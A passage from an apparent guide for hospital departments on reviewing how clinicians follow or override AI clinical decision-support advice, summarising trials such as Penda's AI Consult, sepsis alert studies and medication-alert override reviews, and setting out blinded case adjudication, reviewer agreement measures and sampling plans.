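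Reviewers still found a treatment error in about half the visits where clinicians had the tool. This rate partly reflects how they defined an error, and pairs of reviewers often disagreed about whether there was one. The UCSF commentary *AI-based clinical support in the real world* cautions that the high baseline error rate and the non-standard measure may have inflated the benefit.

The reviewers also saw only the notes, and a more complete note can make the same care look better. By the end, clinicians with the tool wrote notes of about 600 characters, compared with 490 for those without it. The large improvement in history-taking may be partly due to clinicians recording the history more fully. When two language models rated the notes instead, the measured reductions in treatment errors were 19% and 22%, compared with 13% when physicians rated them. Korom and colleagues suggest that these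 reductions may be larger because clinicians had revised their notes in response to a language model.

The tool also took time. The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with it and 13.0 without.

Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference could be due to chance, and only about 39% of patients answered. Patients' behaviour was also a poor guide to the quality of care. Those who reviewers judged had received inappropriate medication were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9% against 12.3%), perhaps because they had got the medicine they wanted.

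Staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the study. In three from each group, following the tool's warnings might have prevented or reduced the harm. These cases included one death in each group. In the AI group, an infant with fever, vomiting and low oxygen died after the tool had issued several red warnings, including one to give oxygen. This happened early in the study, when red warnings didn't always appear and the system didn't yet record acknowledgements, so nobody could establish whether the clinician had ignored the warnings or never seen them.

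None of the reports involved advice that created a new risk. OpenAI, whose GPT-4o model powered the tool, funded the study and took part in the analysis. Several of the researchers worked for Penda.

### The randomised trial that followed

A trial with different funders then tested whether AI Consult helped patients. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool between April and July 2025 (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). The trial counted treatment as a failure if, within 14 days, the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care, or had a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis.

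Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower in the AI group, but this could be due to chance (95% confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher). The direction of the result may have reversed partly because the two groups had a different mix of clinics. For example, one clinic supplied 23% of the AI group but only 9% of the control group.

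The trial was large enough to detect a halving of treatment failure, but it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. The estimated effect ranges from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to 1 more. A separate expert review of 2,000 visits again found better notes, including more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans. There was no clear difference in whether patients with a fever received antibiotics correctly.

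Agweyu and colleagues also had experts examine 1,000 red alerts. They rated 92% of the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts judged the clinician's response unjustified in 71.6% of cases.

At least 289 of the 716 unjustified responses must have been partial acceptances, in which the clinician followed part of the advice, because full acceptances and rejections together totaled only 427. A log that counted partial acceptance as acceptance would show a 77% acceptance rate, and reviewers who looked only at rejections would miss all of these unjustified partial acceptances.

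The trial gave clinicians no extra incentives to use the tool, so it doesn't show whether coaching would have improved patients' outcomes. It also used GPT-4o, which newer models have since surpassed.

In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), health workers at two clinics in Nigeria drafted a complete care plan, saw a language model's feedback and then decided whether to revise the plan. Neither Penda study asked clinicians for a complete plan before showing any advice. The health workers in Nigeria changed their prescribing for more than half of the patients. Physicians at the clinics also saw and treated the same patients, so unlike the Penda reviewers, they didn't have to rely on the health worker's notes to assess the plans. They made their assessments without knowing which plans the model had influenced.

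### Matching AI results with radiology reports

Assess-AI, a registry run by the American College of Radiology, compares AI results with radiologists' final reports on the same scans across many hospitals. A language model extracts the relevant finding from each report. If the AI flagged bleeding in the brain, for example, the language model determines whether the radiologist reported bleeding. Each site can compare its rate of agreement with national figures and examine its own cases where the AI and the radiologist disagreed.

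The registry can show that a tool has started to disagree with radiologists more often, perhaps after a software update or a change of scanner. But the radiologist's report is a poor standard for judging the AI's accuracy if the radiologist saw the AI result before writing it. If the radiologist accepts a false finding and includes it in the report, the comparison counts the AI as correct.

Suppose a tool reads 1,000 scans and gets 50 wrong, and radiologists report the other 950 correctly. Without seeing the tool's results, the radiologists would disagree with it on 40 of those 50, so concordance would be 96%. After seeing the results, they disagree on only 25, which raises concordance to 97.5% but gives 15 more patients a wrong report. A site whose radiologists defer to the tool would therefore compare well with the national figures.

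Reviewing only the discordant cases would miss the 25 shared errors, because they all count as agreement. To find such errors, a department could have a second radiologist read a random sample of concordant scans without seeing the AI result or the first report. Later scans, surgery or laboratory results can also provide a more independent answer for some patients. The discordant cases need checking too, since the language model may have misread the report, or the radiologist may have left out a finding that didn't matter.

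### When physicians respond to sepsis alerts

*Factors driving provider adoption of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system* (Henry, Adams and colleagues, 2022) is one of the largest studies of how clinicians respond to hospital alerts. It followed the use of TREWS, a machine-learning system that warns of sepsis, at five US hospitals over two years. A physician or another senior clinician evaluated 89% of the alerts and confirmed 38% of those as possible sepsis, or about a third of all alerts. Among patients who had sepsis, the median time to the first antibiotic order was 1.85 hours shorter if a clinician had confirmed the alert within three hours.

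A companion study, *Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes after implementation of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system for sepsis* (2022), covered 6,877 patients who had an alert before receiving any antibiotics. After adjustment for the patients' condition, the in-hospital death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower among those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours.

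This doesn't prove that prompt responses saved lives. Of two patients with the same risk score, one may have a high fever and an obvious chest infection, so the physician confirms the alert at once. The other may have heart failure and vague symptoms, so the physician spends hours working out what is wrong. The second patient may be more likely to die however quickly anyone responds to the alert. A prompt response may also mean that the ward was well staffed that day, which would help patients in other ways. The researchers adjusted for severity of illness, but they couldn't adjust for everything a physician sees at the bedside.

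The opposite bias is also possible, because prompt responses could appear harmful if physicians respond fastest to the patients who look closest to death.

Researchers can avoid much of this problem by randomising who gets the alerts. Arabi and colleagues (2024) did this in *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards*, a trial in Saudi Arabia that switched on alerts ward by ward in a random order. After adjustment, deaths in hospital within 90 days were 15% lower with the alerts. The system used a simple rule instead of AI, and the trial tested the effect of having alerts, not of responding to them quickly. The trial is good evidence that sepsis alerts can help, but a reviewer still can't assume that a particular patient died because a physician responded late.

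### Why adherence varies so much

Clinicians' reported adherence to advice can differ greatly even among tools for the same disease. *Improving Medication Safety in Chronic Kidney Disease* (Ismail, Sauriasari and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 randomised trials of decision support for kidney patients, who often need lower doses because their bodies clear some drugs slowly. Most of the tools used fixed rules instead of AI. In the few trials that measured adherence, it ranged from 17% to 74%.

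The barriers included too many alerts, too little time or training, and technical faults. The tools also differed. One warned doctors as they ordered drugs in an emergency department, while another sent guideline reminders to dialysis centres in several European countries. Doctors may well have followed them at different rates as a result.

The range may not be reliable, because Ismail and colleagues don't explain what each trial counted as adherence. They also report 17% and 74% as dosing results from two of the same trials, where 17% was the rate of appropriate dosing with the tool in one and 74% was the rate of excessive dosing without it in the other. The range may therefore mix different measures, which makes it unsuitable as a benchmark for a department.

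Adherence also includes patients who would have received the recommended care anyway. In another of the trials, clinicians with decision support took the recommended action for 49.9% of patients, compared with 34.6% for clinicians without it. The tool therefore seems to have changed care for only about 15% of patients.

Good logs are also useful only if someone analyses them. Kuria, Kamau and colleagues (2026), in *Human-supervised, large language model-based clinical decision support aligned to national newborn protocols*, evaluated a tool for newborn care in Kenyan public hospitals. Clinicians had to acknowledge, modify or reject every recommendation before continuing, and the system logged each response. The evaluation covered the quality of the advice but not how often clinicians accepted it.

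Experts rated 75% of 118 recommendations correct, 15% partly correct and 10% incorrect, although 96% of the citations were accurate. Many of the disagreements concerned doses for extremely premature babies. The logs could have shown whether clinicians rejected incorrect recommendations more often than correct ones. This matters especially here because more than half of the staff surveyed said their main concern was over-dependence on the technology.

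## How can a reviewer tell whether following or departing from the advice met the standard of care?

A decision to follow or depart from AI advice met the standard of care if a reasonably competent physician could have made the same decision with the information this physician had or should have obtained. A good first step is to compare both the advice and the decision with a clinical guideline. But a guideline can be wrong for a particular patient, so the reviewer also has to read the case, preferably without knowing the outcome.

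### Comparing the advice, the decision and the guideline

The three can line up in five ways.

| Pattern | Example | What the reviewer should ask |
|---|---|---|
| All three agree | No scan after a minor head injury | Does the guideline cover this patient? |
| Only the tool differs | The tool recommends thyroid hormone at once, but the guideline and the physician wait for blood tests | Was any other part of the advice worth taking? |
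| Only the guideline differs | The tool recommends an antibiotic for a child's cold, and the physician prescribes it | Did the physician have a reason besides the advice? |
| Only the physician differs | The tool and the guideline favour a second blood pressure drug, but the physician doesn't add one | Does something about the patient justify this? |
| All three differ | The physician chooses a third antibiotic because the patient is allergic to the guideline's choice and the tool's choice would interact with another drug | Is the physician's choice an acceptable alternative? |

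The fourth pattern looks the worst in the record, because the physician has overridden the tool and departed from the guideline. Suppose the patient is a 79-year-old man with Parkinson's disease whose blood pressure drops when he stands up. He has fallen twice this month and says he would rather accept a somewhat higher risk of stroke than risk another fall. The physician gives good care by not adding the drug, recording the patient's standing blood pressure and what he said, and arranging to see him again in a month. If the note were blank, the reviewer would have to ask the physician for the reason before reaching a conclusion.

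Agreement between all three isn't proof of good care either, because the guideline may not cover the patient.

Reviewers also need the right edition of the guideline. Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, compared editions of BMJ Best Practice, a reference work that summarises guidelines for clinicians. In one of their examples, the US edition recommends a statin for a 46-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes and a low risk of heart disease, but the international edition, which follows UK guidance, does not. A British physician who rejects a tool's advice to prescribe a statin may therefore be following the local guideline.

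Guidelines also change. In 2025, a US guideline lowered the ten-year cardiovascular risk at which patients with mildly raised blood pressure should start medication from 10% to 7.5%. A physician who held off medicating such a patient with a risk of 8% in 2024 was following the guideline in force at the time, and a reviewer shouldn't apply the new threshold to that decision.

When advice has several parts, the reviewer needs to compare each part with the standard of care separately. In another of Bergamaschi and colleagues' cases, a 45-year-old woman had symptoms of an underactive thyroid. The physician's first plan left out one of the recommended blood tests. The AI tool suggested that test, but also recommended starting a full dose of thyroid hormone immediately. The physician added the test but refused to start the hormone before the results came back.

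### Turning a guideline into criteria

Reviewers can apply a guideline consistently only if they have agreed on who is eligible, what action is due and when, and which exceptions count. The first three rows below come from a tuberculosis case in Bergamaschi and colleagues' study. The exceptions are examples a department might add.

| Part of the criterion | Suspected tuberculosis |
|---|---|
| Who is eligible | An adult who has coughed for at least four weeks, with blood in the phlegm, weight loss and night sweats, and hasn't improved on an antibiotic |
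| What action is due | Chest X-ray, three sputum samples, HIV test, and advice to wear a mask and avoid public transport |
| By when | Mask immediately; follow-up within 48 to 72 hours |
| Which exceptions count | Another clinic has already done the tests; the patient understands the risk and declines them |

The physician in this case listed tuberculosis fourth among the possible diagnoses, ordered a chest CT but no sputum tests, and planned to see the patient in a week. A reviewer can use the criteria to identify exactly what was missing.

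Bergamaschi and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, used a language model to extract criteria from 436 BMJ Best Practice articles. For treatment, the model built decision trees that branched on factors such as severity, other illnesses and the response to earlier drugs. Fixed rules then checked for structural faults, such as a branch that ended without a treatment. A language model also compared each tree with the original article to catch errors, omissions and additions. The researchers used the results to write thousands of fictitious cases, but specialists did not check each one.

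A department could prepare criteria in a similar way, but its physicians would need to settle the points the guideline leaves open. For example, if a guideline says to "consider" a drug, the department has to decide whether a physician departs from the guideline by not prescribing the drug, or only by not considering it. *Rethinking Guideline Delivery in Nephrology* (van Kruijsdijk, Pieters and colleagues, 2026) supports making guidelines machine-readable, but warns that their trade-offs are often difficult to fit into a brief prompt. Yes-or-no criteria are likely to have the same problem.

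A simple pass or fail would also treat a forgotten routine test and a dangerous dose as equally bad. Bergamaschi and colleagues used four scores instead:

- **4, adherent or acceptable:** The plan matches the recommendation or is an appropriate alternative, such as an equivalent drug.
- **3, minor deviation:** The plan is safe but not ideal, such as ordering a test too early.
- **2, moderate deviation:** The plan has a clinically significant omission or a poor choice, but no immediate risk of severe harm.
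- **1, major deviation:** The plan includes an unsafe dose or a treatment the patient shouldn't have, or misses a life-threatening warning sign.

A small experiment tested the scale with nine primary care physicians. Each of 200 cases went to one physician, who wrote a plan, saw an AI recommendation and could then revise the plan. An AI grader scored both versions without being told which was which. The share of plans scoring 4 rose from 50.5% to 70.0%. Scores went up in 51 cases and down in 6.

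The experiment had no group that revised its plans without AI, so some of the improvement may have come from taking a second look. The low starting figure doesn't show that half of the care was substandard, because only 2% of the first plans had a major deviation and more than half of the cases involved hospital or specialist care, which primary care physicians don't usually provide. The scoring also favours long lists. A physician who plans to do two tests now and a third next week if necessary could score lower than an AI tool that lists all three.

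Bergamaschi and colleagues say that adherence to a guideline for one disease is an imperfect measure of quality, especially for older patients with several conditions. A low adherence score is therefore a good reason to read the case, but not enough to conclude that the physician fell below the standard of care.

### How reviewers have judged overrides of medication alerts

Hospitals have been judging clinicians' overrides of computer alerts since long before language models. Usually, clinicians agree on criteria in advance, and more than one reviewer checks the patient's chart against them. Most of the alerts studied came from fixed rules, but the method should also work for AI advice.

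Cho, Slight and colleagues (2014), in *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, examined alerts from 2009 to 2011 about drugs that can be unsafe for patients with poor kidney function. Six clinicians wrote the criteria and revised them until they agreed on more than 90% of 50 test cases. Reviewers then checked three things in the chart:

1. how the patient's kidney function had changed over the previous six months
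2. whether the record supported the prescriber's stated reason for the override
3. whether the patient had already tried substitute drugs.

A researcher and then a physician reviewed each case, and a third reviewer helped settle disagreements. They judged 85 of 289 overrides (29.4%) appropriate. The most common reason prescribers gave was that the patient had tolerated the drug before, but reviewers judged only about a third of those overrides appropriate. Someone therefore has to check the logged reason against the chart, even when it sounds plausible.

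The results also show why a high override rate is weak evidence against an individual. The 25 prescribers with the highest rates overrode 95% of their alerts, compared with 79% for the other 10. But similar shares of the two groups' overrides were appropriate (28% and 32%).

Other types of alert produced very different results. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined drug interaction alerts from the same period, also in primary care practices affiliated with Harvard teaching hospitals, and judged 68.2% of 496 overrides appropriate. A review of 23 studies by Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reports overall appropriateness rates from 29.4% to 100%. Given this range, a department can't assume that any particular rate is normal.

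Park, Chae and colleagues (2022) judged the alert and the physician's response separately in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*. Three clinicians reviewed 382 medication alerts from an emergency department in Seoul in 2019 and 2020.

| | Appropriate response | Inappropriate response | Couldn't decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Appropriate alert** | 13 | 15 | 0 |
| **Inappropriate alert** | 340 | 8 | 6 |

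Physicians responded appropriately to 92.4% of the alerts, mostly by overriding alerts that had no value for the patient. They mishandled 15 of the 28 alerts that were appropriate. Park and colleagues chose types of alert that physicians often overrode, so these figures don't describe all alerts. Still, a department that reports only the overall share of appropriate responses could easily miss a serious problem with how physicians handle the few alerts that matter.

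### Adjudicating a case step by step

Reviewers who know that a patient died may judge a decision more harshly than they otherwise would, which is called outcome bias. Hindsight bias is the related tendency to think the outcome was more predictable than it was.

*Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation* reports an experiment at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands in which 62 supervisors of trainee general practitioners scored diagnostic decisions in six written cases. The two versions of each case differed only in a final sentence stating whether the patient did well or badly. The average score was 6.26 out of 10 after a good outcome and 5.25 after a bad one. Scores from 1 to 5 meant insufficient performance, so the outcome alone could change whether a supervisor passed or failed the same decision.

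Giving reviewers the full chart may make hindsight bias worse. *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias*, a study of emergency care, suggests that reviewers with more information may search it for signs that confirm the bad outcome, such as slight changes on a heart tracing that meant little at the time.

The following procedure reduces these biases, along with reviewers' own tendency to defer to AI advice:

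1. **Hide the outcome.** A coordinator who won't judge the case cuts off the record at the time of the decision. This counters outcome bias and hindsight bias.
2. **Hide the AI advice.** The coordinator also removes the tool's output and any mention of it in the notes. Otherwise, automation bias could lead reviewers to treat the advice as the right answer.
3. **Judge the care.** Two reviewers separately compare the decision with the criteria, consider any reason for an exception, and record a score. Working separately stops one from swaying the other, and using two makes the result less dependent on one person's strictness.
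4. **Reveal the advice and judge its use.** The reviewers decide whether the advice was sound given what was known at the time, and whether the physician had good reason to follow or reject it. They keep their first score on file, so that anyone can see whether the advice changed their minds.

If the two reviewers disagree, they can discuss the case and bring in a third. The coordinator can reveal the outcome once the reviewers have recorded their judgements. The department may need the outcome to find out whether the tool's advice was correct.

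For the man with the headache, the record would stop at 14:41, when the physician discharged him, so the reviewers wouldn't know that he came back with bleeding inside the skull. They would see a fall, a normal examination, an empty medication list and no sign that anyone had asked about blood thinners. They might well conclude that a competent physician would have asked. In the fourth step they would see the recommendation to scan and the physician's reason for rejecting it. The main failing was the incomplete history, and the physician might have made the same mistake without the tool.

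The reviewers should also ask why the medication list was empty. Telling this physician to take AI advice more seriously wouldn't fix the list, yet *Investigators are human too* notes that recommendations after serious incidents mostly target individuals, with reminders or retraining, rather than faults in the system.

Hiding the outcome works only if reviewers can't guess it. If a department reviews only cases that went wrong, reviewers will know that the patient came to harm. The department should therefore mix in similar cases with good outcomes.

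Hiding the advice from the reviewers can also hide information the physician had. For example, the tool might have flagged an old scan showing a weak blood vessel. The reviewers could reasonably find the care acceptable in the third step, then conclude in the fourth that the physician should have acted on the tool's information. They should record both judgements.

### How far do reviewers agree?

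Physicians often disagree about whether a colleague made a mistake. In the Penda study, two physicians independently rated 1,387 of the visits on a five-point scale. Their ratings were within one point of each other on history-taking for 77.8% of these visits and on diagnosis for 69.1%. This is a generous definition of agreement, because one physician could give a 2, which counted as an error, and the other a 3, which did not. Two people choosing scores at random would be within one point 52% of the time.

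Kappa is a stricter measure that corrects for chance agreement. It is 1 when reviewers always agree, 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often.

Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (100% − chance agreement)

Suppose two reviewers each find a diagnostic error in a third of visits. If they picked those visits at random, both would find an error in 1/9 of visits and neither would in 4/9, so they would agree 56% of the time. If they actually agree 66% of the time, kappa is (66 − 56) ÷ (100 − 56), or 0.23.

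Korom and colleagues report the same kappa for diagnostic errors at Penda. In this example, when one reviewer finds an error, the other finds one in the same visit only about half the time. Penda's reviewers had received training and sample cases for every score, so training alone doesn't prevent this disagreement. A department shouldn't act against a physician based on one reviewer's opinion.

Two language models, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3, also rated the Penda notes. The table shows how often each pair of raters gave scores within one point of each other, with kappa in brackets for their agreement on whether there was an error.

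| | Two physicians | GPT-4.1 and a physician | o3 and a physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 77.8% (0.26) | 87.0% (0.28) | 86.6% (0.31) |
| Tests | 66.0% (0.29) | 65.1% (0.27) | 70.5% (0.29) |
| Diagnosis | 69.1% (0.23) | 75.0% (0.28) | 78.1% (0.31) |
| Treatment | 67.1% (0.22) | 75.6% (0.35) | 76.0% (0.34) |

In most comparisons, the models agreed with physicians at least as well as physicians agreed with each other. But the kappa values were still low, and agreement doesn't show that either rater was right.

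Reviewers have agreed much more closely in studies of overrides, probably because the questions were narrower. Kappa was 0.93 in Cho and colleagues' study and between 0.79 and 0.97 in the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed. Reviewers can agree more easily on whether a patient's kidney function was stable for six months than on whether a diagnosis was good enough.

Park and colleagues are an exception, reporting a kappa of 0.47 for the alerts and only 0.28 for the physicians' responses. The lower kappa still corresponds to agreement on roughly 90% of cases, because reviewers who find about 92% of responses appropriate would agree about 86% of the time by chance. Departments should report both percentage agreement and kappa, because either can mislead on its own.

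Some reviewers are also consistently stricter than others. In *An instrument for quality assurance in work capacity evaluation*, 18 physicians judged the same set of medical reports on people's ability to work. The most lenient physician found no gaps in the argument in 83% of the reports, and the strictest in only 22%. If each reviewer always judged the same colleagues, those colleagues' scores would depend heavily on how strict their reviewer was. A department can reduce this problem by rotating reviewers and having them all score some of the same cases.

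### Using AI to help with the review

An AI reviewer could read far more cases than physicians have time for. In Bergamaschi and colleagues' study, an AI grader's scores exactly matched physicians' scores on 178 of 200 AI-written plans (89%). However, the researchers had adjusted the grader's instructions using those same plans, so it may do worse on new ones. The physicians had rated only one plan a major deviation, so the test provides almost no evidence of whether the grader would catch dangerous care. The study also didn't compare the grader with physicians on physician-written plans, which a peer reviewer would be judging.

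An AI reviewer may also make the same errors as the tool that gave the advice, especially if both use the same model. For now, it makes more sense to use AI to select cases for physicians to review than to judge whether a physician met the standard of care.

Showing AI ratings to human reviewers can change their judgments. *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence in Quality Assessment* (McLeod, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studied 10 licensed therapists who worked as auditors at Headway, a US network of mental health providers. They checked notes from patients' first appointments against 13 requirements, such as whether the clinician had asked about suicidal thoughts. They reviewed 9,711 notes without AI, then another 2,677 after Headway began showing them a pass or fail recommendation from Claude Sonnet 4 for each requirement, with an explanation.

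The average pass rate rose by only about 2 percentage points, but individual changes ranged from a fall of 35 points to a rise of 35. McLeod and colleagues describe these as changes per auditor, but they are probably changes in how one auditor marked one requirement, because 10 auditors' overall rates couldn't have both that range and the reported standard deviation of about 10 points. The largest changes occurred where auditors agreed with the AI more than 90% of the time. For example, auditors passed more notes on trauma history and fewer on whether the treatment plan was evidence-based.

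The study can't show whether the auditors became more accurate, because nobody independently established which notes should have passed. Details of a patient's trauma can be scattered through a note, so the AI may have pointed out passages that auditors used to miss. Or the auditors may have stopped looking and accepted the AI's answer. Either change would raise both the pass rate and agreement with the AI. The notes also came from different months, so their quality may have differed.

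To find out which explanation is right, a department could have experienced reviewers judge a random sample of notes from both periods without seeing the AI's ratings or the auditors' decisions. It could also keep hiding the AI's rating in a random share of new cases until the auditor has recorded a decision. If seeing the rating first makes auditors more accurate, the AI is helping, but if it only makes them agree with the AI more often, they are probably deferring to it.

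## How can a department run the review?

A department can review reliance in a repeating cycle. It picks one tool and one decision, has reviewers judge a sample of cases, looks for the cause of any errors, responds, and then samples again. The sample must include cases where physicians followed the advice, because over-reliance can only appear in those cases.

Suppose three emergency departments share the head-injury tool, which makes 2,000 recommendations a month for or against a CT scan. Physicians follow 1,840 of them and override 160. One cycle might go like this:

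1. The medical director picks one decision, whether to scan adults after a minor head injury, and confirms which version of the tool is running.
2. Physicians from the three departments agree on criteria, such as when a blood thinner calls for a scan. They also agree on what result would make them act.
3. An analyst draws cases from the log: some followed recommendations, some overrides, and some cases where a later event suggests a mistake.
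4. Two reviewers judge each case, at first without seeing the outcome or the advice.
5. The director looks for a cause that several errors share. Perhaps the medication list was empty in most of them.
6. The department addresses that cause, for example by having the tool display a warning when it has no medication list.
7. Three months later, the analyst draws new cases in the same way, and the director checks whether the problem has become less common.

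An NHS trust took a similar approach with software that detects fractures. *Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* describes how staff studied disagreements between clinicians and the AI and ran plan-do-study-act cycles, in which a team tries a change, measures the result and adjusts. They turned recurring problems into a checklist for the trust's other AI projects.

It helps to make one change per cycle. Otherwise, as with Penda's coaching, it's hard to tell what made the difference.

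### Who sees the results

Most people involved don't need to know which physician made which decision.

| Person or group | What they see |
|---|---|
| Reviewers | The case, without the physician's name |
| Physician | Their own cases with the reviewers' comments, and the department's totals |
| Review lead | Names and cases, to notice patterns |
| Department meeting | Totals, and a few anonymised cases chosen for teaching |
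| Staff responsible for the tool, and its vendor | Errors by version and type of patient, without physicians' names |
| Committee that decides on privileges | A physician's cases, but only after a trigger the medical staff defined in advance |

Totals can still identify someone. If only one physician works nights at the smallest site, the night-shift figure for that site is that physician's score, so the director should combine it with other figures before showing it to anyone. Before the analyst collects any names, the director should also agree with the hospital's lawyers on how confidential the findings will be.

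### How many cases to draw

Reviewers who read all 160 overrides would learn how often physicians rejected good advice, but they could not detect over-reliance, because the physicians departed from the advice in all of those cases.

If the advice was wrong in 3% of the 1,840 followed cases, physicians followed wrong advice about 55 times that month. A random sample of 60 followed cases would contain 1.8 of these on average. The chance that it contains none is 0.97^60, or about 16%, so reviewers would find no over-reliance in roughly one month out of six.

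Finding none in 60 is only weak reassurance. It is compatible with a true rate of nearly 5%, which would be about 90 cases a month. Larger samples help, but slowly:

| Followed cases sampled | Wrong advice found, if the true rate is 3% | Chance of finding none | 95% confidence interval for the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | About 2 | 16% | 0.4–11.5% |
| 100 | 3 | 5% | 0.6–8.5% |
| 300 | 9 | Under 0.1% | 1.4–5.6% |
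| 720 | About 22 | Under 0.1% | 1.9–4.6% |

A sample of 60 a month adds up to 720 in a year, so the error rate is worth reporting annually but not monthly. If reviewers find one error in March and three in April, the director has no reason to think anything changed.

This also makes the last step of the cycle harder. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 3% to 1.5%, the department would need about 1,500 followed cases before the change and another 1,500 after it. At 60 a month, that would take more than four years. Checking something common and close to the cause is more practical. If physicians asked about blood thinners in half of cases before the change and in 80% afterwards, about 40 cases from each period would usually be enough to detect the improvement.

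Reviewers also need a random sample of the overrides, perhaps 30 of the 160. Adding 40 suspicious cases would bring the total to 130 a month. If two reviewers each spend 10 minutes on every case, the review would take about 43 hours a month, so many departments would have to sample fewer cases or run the review for only part of the year.

### Using triggers to find more errors

A trigger is an event that marks a case as worth reading. Useful triggers include a return visit within 72 hours, another physician later changing the diagnosis, a pathology result that contradicts the decision, and a physician accepting a long recommendation faster than anyone could read it.

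Staff reports can also trigger a review. Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026) describes how Duke Health, which manages more than 100 algorithms, is adding a flag to its safety reports so staff can mark that AI was involved. Staff can send concerns that aren't about safety to a separate inbox. MedStar Health has a similar reporting mechanism, but Raj Ratwani, who directs its human factors centre, calls it "a weak solution" because staff may not realise that AI contributed to a problem.

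Suppose the triggers pick out 40 of the 1,840 followed cases, and reviewers find that the advice was wrong in 12 of them. A random sample of 40 would have contained about one such case. The triggers are a good way to find errors to learn from, but they would miss 43 of the month's 55 errors.

The triggered cases also can't give the department its error rate. Their error rate is 30%, which is far too high for followed cases in general. Dividing the 12 errors by all 1,840 cases gives 0.7%, which is too low because it assumes the unread cases had no errors. For a fair estimate, the analyst can draw the random sample of 60 from the 1,800 cases without a trigger, so that each error in the sample represents 30. If reviewers find one, the estimate is 12 + 30 = 42 errors, or 2.3% of followed cases. If they find two, it is 72, or 3.9%. Because one extra error changes the estimate this much, the analyst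 should again combine several months of results before reporting a rate.

Triggers also catch some kinds of mistake more often than others. A patient with a missed bleed will probably come back, but a patient who had an unnecessary scan has no reason to. Pathology results exist only for patients who had tissue removed. A department that relied on return visits alone would mostly find cases where physicians should have ordered a scan, and might respond by encouraging all physicians to order more.

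One way around this is to choose cases by difficulty rather than outcome. *Beyond Time Saved*, which is about AI software that drafts clinical notes, recommends spot checks of encounters that contain a lot of information, such as first consultations and complex shared decisions. A department could do the same with patients who take many drugs or have several diseases. Reviewers also couldn't infer from a case's selection that something had gone wrong.

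### What would physicians decide without the tool?

A department can learn what physicians would have decided without the advice by asking for their decision before they see the advice, withholding it in some cases, or using test cases.

First decisions take the least time to collect from real patients. *Beyond Time Saved* suggests having clinicians write their own brief version of about 1 in 20 notes before they look at the AI's. The same rate for the head-injury tool would give 100 first decisions a month. At half a minute each, they would take less than an hour of physicians' time a month across the three departments. The software should choose the cases at random, because physicians would probably pick easy ones on quiet days.

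In the ear study, the physician was right and the tool was wrong in about 3% of cases. At that rate, the department would collect 36 such cases in a year. That is enough for a rough RSR for the whole department, but if 40 physicians take part, each would have about one case, too few to assess each one. The ethical problems are small as long as the software exempts urgent cases, because every patient still gets the benefit of the advice. The main drawback is that committing to an answer may make physicians less willing to change it, as in the experiment with veterinary radiologists.

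A department can avoid that problem by withholding the advice for a random share of patients or physicians. The tool still runs in the background, as in Penda's shadow mode, and reviewers compare decisions made with and without the advice. This is the best way to find out whether the tool improves care overall, but it takes many cases. If physicians make errors in 10% of cases without the tool and 7% with it, the department would need about 1,350 cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Reviewers also can't tell from this comparison whether the advice changed any particular decision.

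Withholding the tool's advice is ethically difficult because some patients may miss a warning that would have helped them. This is easiest to justify before a full launch, when nobody knows whether the tool helps, and much harder once good evidence shows a benefit. A department shouldn't withhold warnings about immediate dangers just to measure reliance. Any plan to withhold advice needs ethical review and a rule for stopping early. Physicians also need to know when the tool is off, or they may assume that no warning means it found nothing wrong.

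A department can use test cases to review how physicians rely on AI without putting patients at risk. It writes cases with known answers, attaches correct AI advice to some and wrong advice to others, and gives every physician the same set. Twenty cases at three minutes each take an hour, and 10 of them can contain wrong advice. A physician using a tool that is wrong 5% of the time would need to see about 200 patients to encounter 10 wrong recommendations in practice. The results aren't precise enough to rank individuals, and physicians may behave differently when they know they are being tested.

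Such tests work well for teaching. Ratwani describes simulations in which physicians answered patients' messages using AI drafts that contained an error, and 75% missed it. Ratwani said that people are generally poor at spotting such errors and that the purpose wasn't to catch anyone out. Physicians should know beforehand that some of the advice in a test is wrong. Planting wrong advice in real patients' records would be dangerous and would give physicians good reason to distrust the tool and the department.

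A department could also run the same test cases through the AI tool after each update, then ask physicians to try any case where the advice has got worse. MedStar is working towards recurring assessments of its AI tools, modelled on the decision support assessment used by the Leapfrog Group, a US non-profit that rates hospitals.

### Does using AI make physicians worse without it?

A department might also want physicians to handle some cases without the tool, because they could lose skills they no longer practise. They would need those skills when the tool was unavailable, and to notice when it was wrong.

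The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI software highlights possible growths on the video as the endoscopist examines the bowel. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres, comparing colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced the software with those done without it in the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 226 of 795 colonoscopies before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%). This is a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

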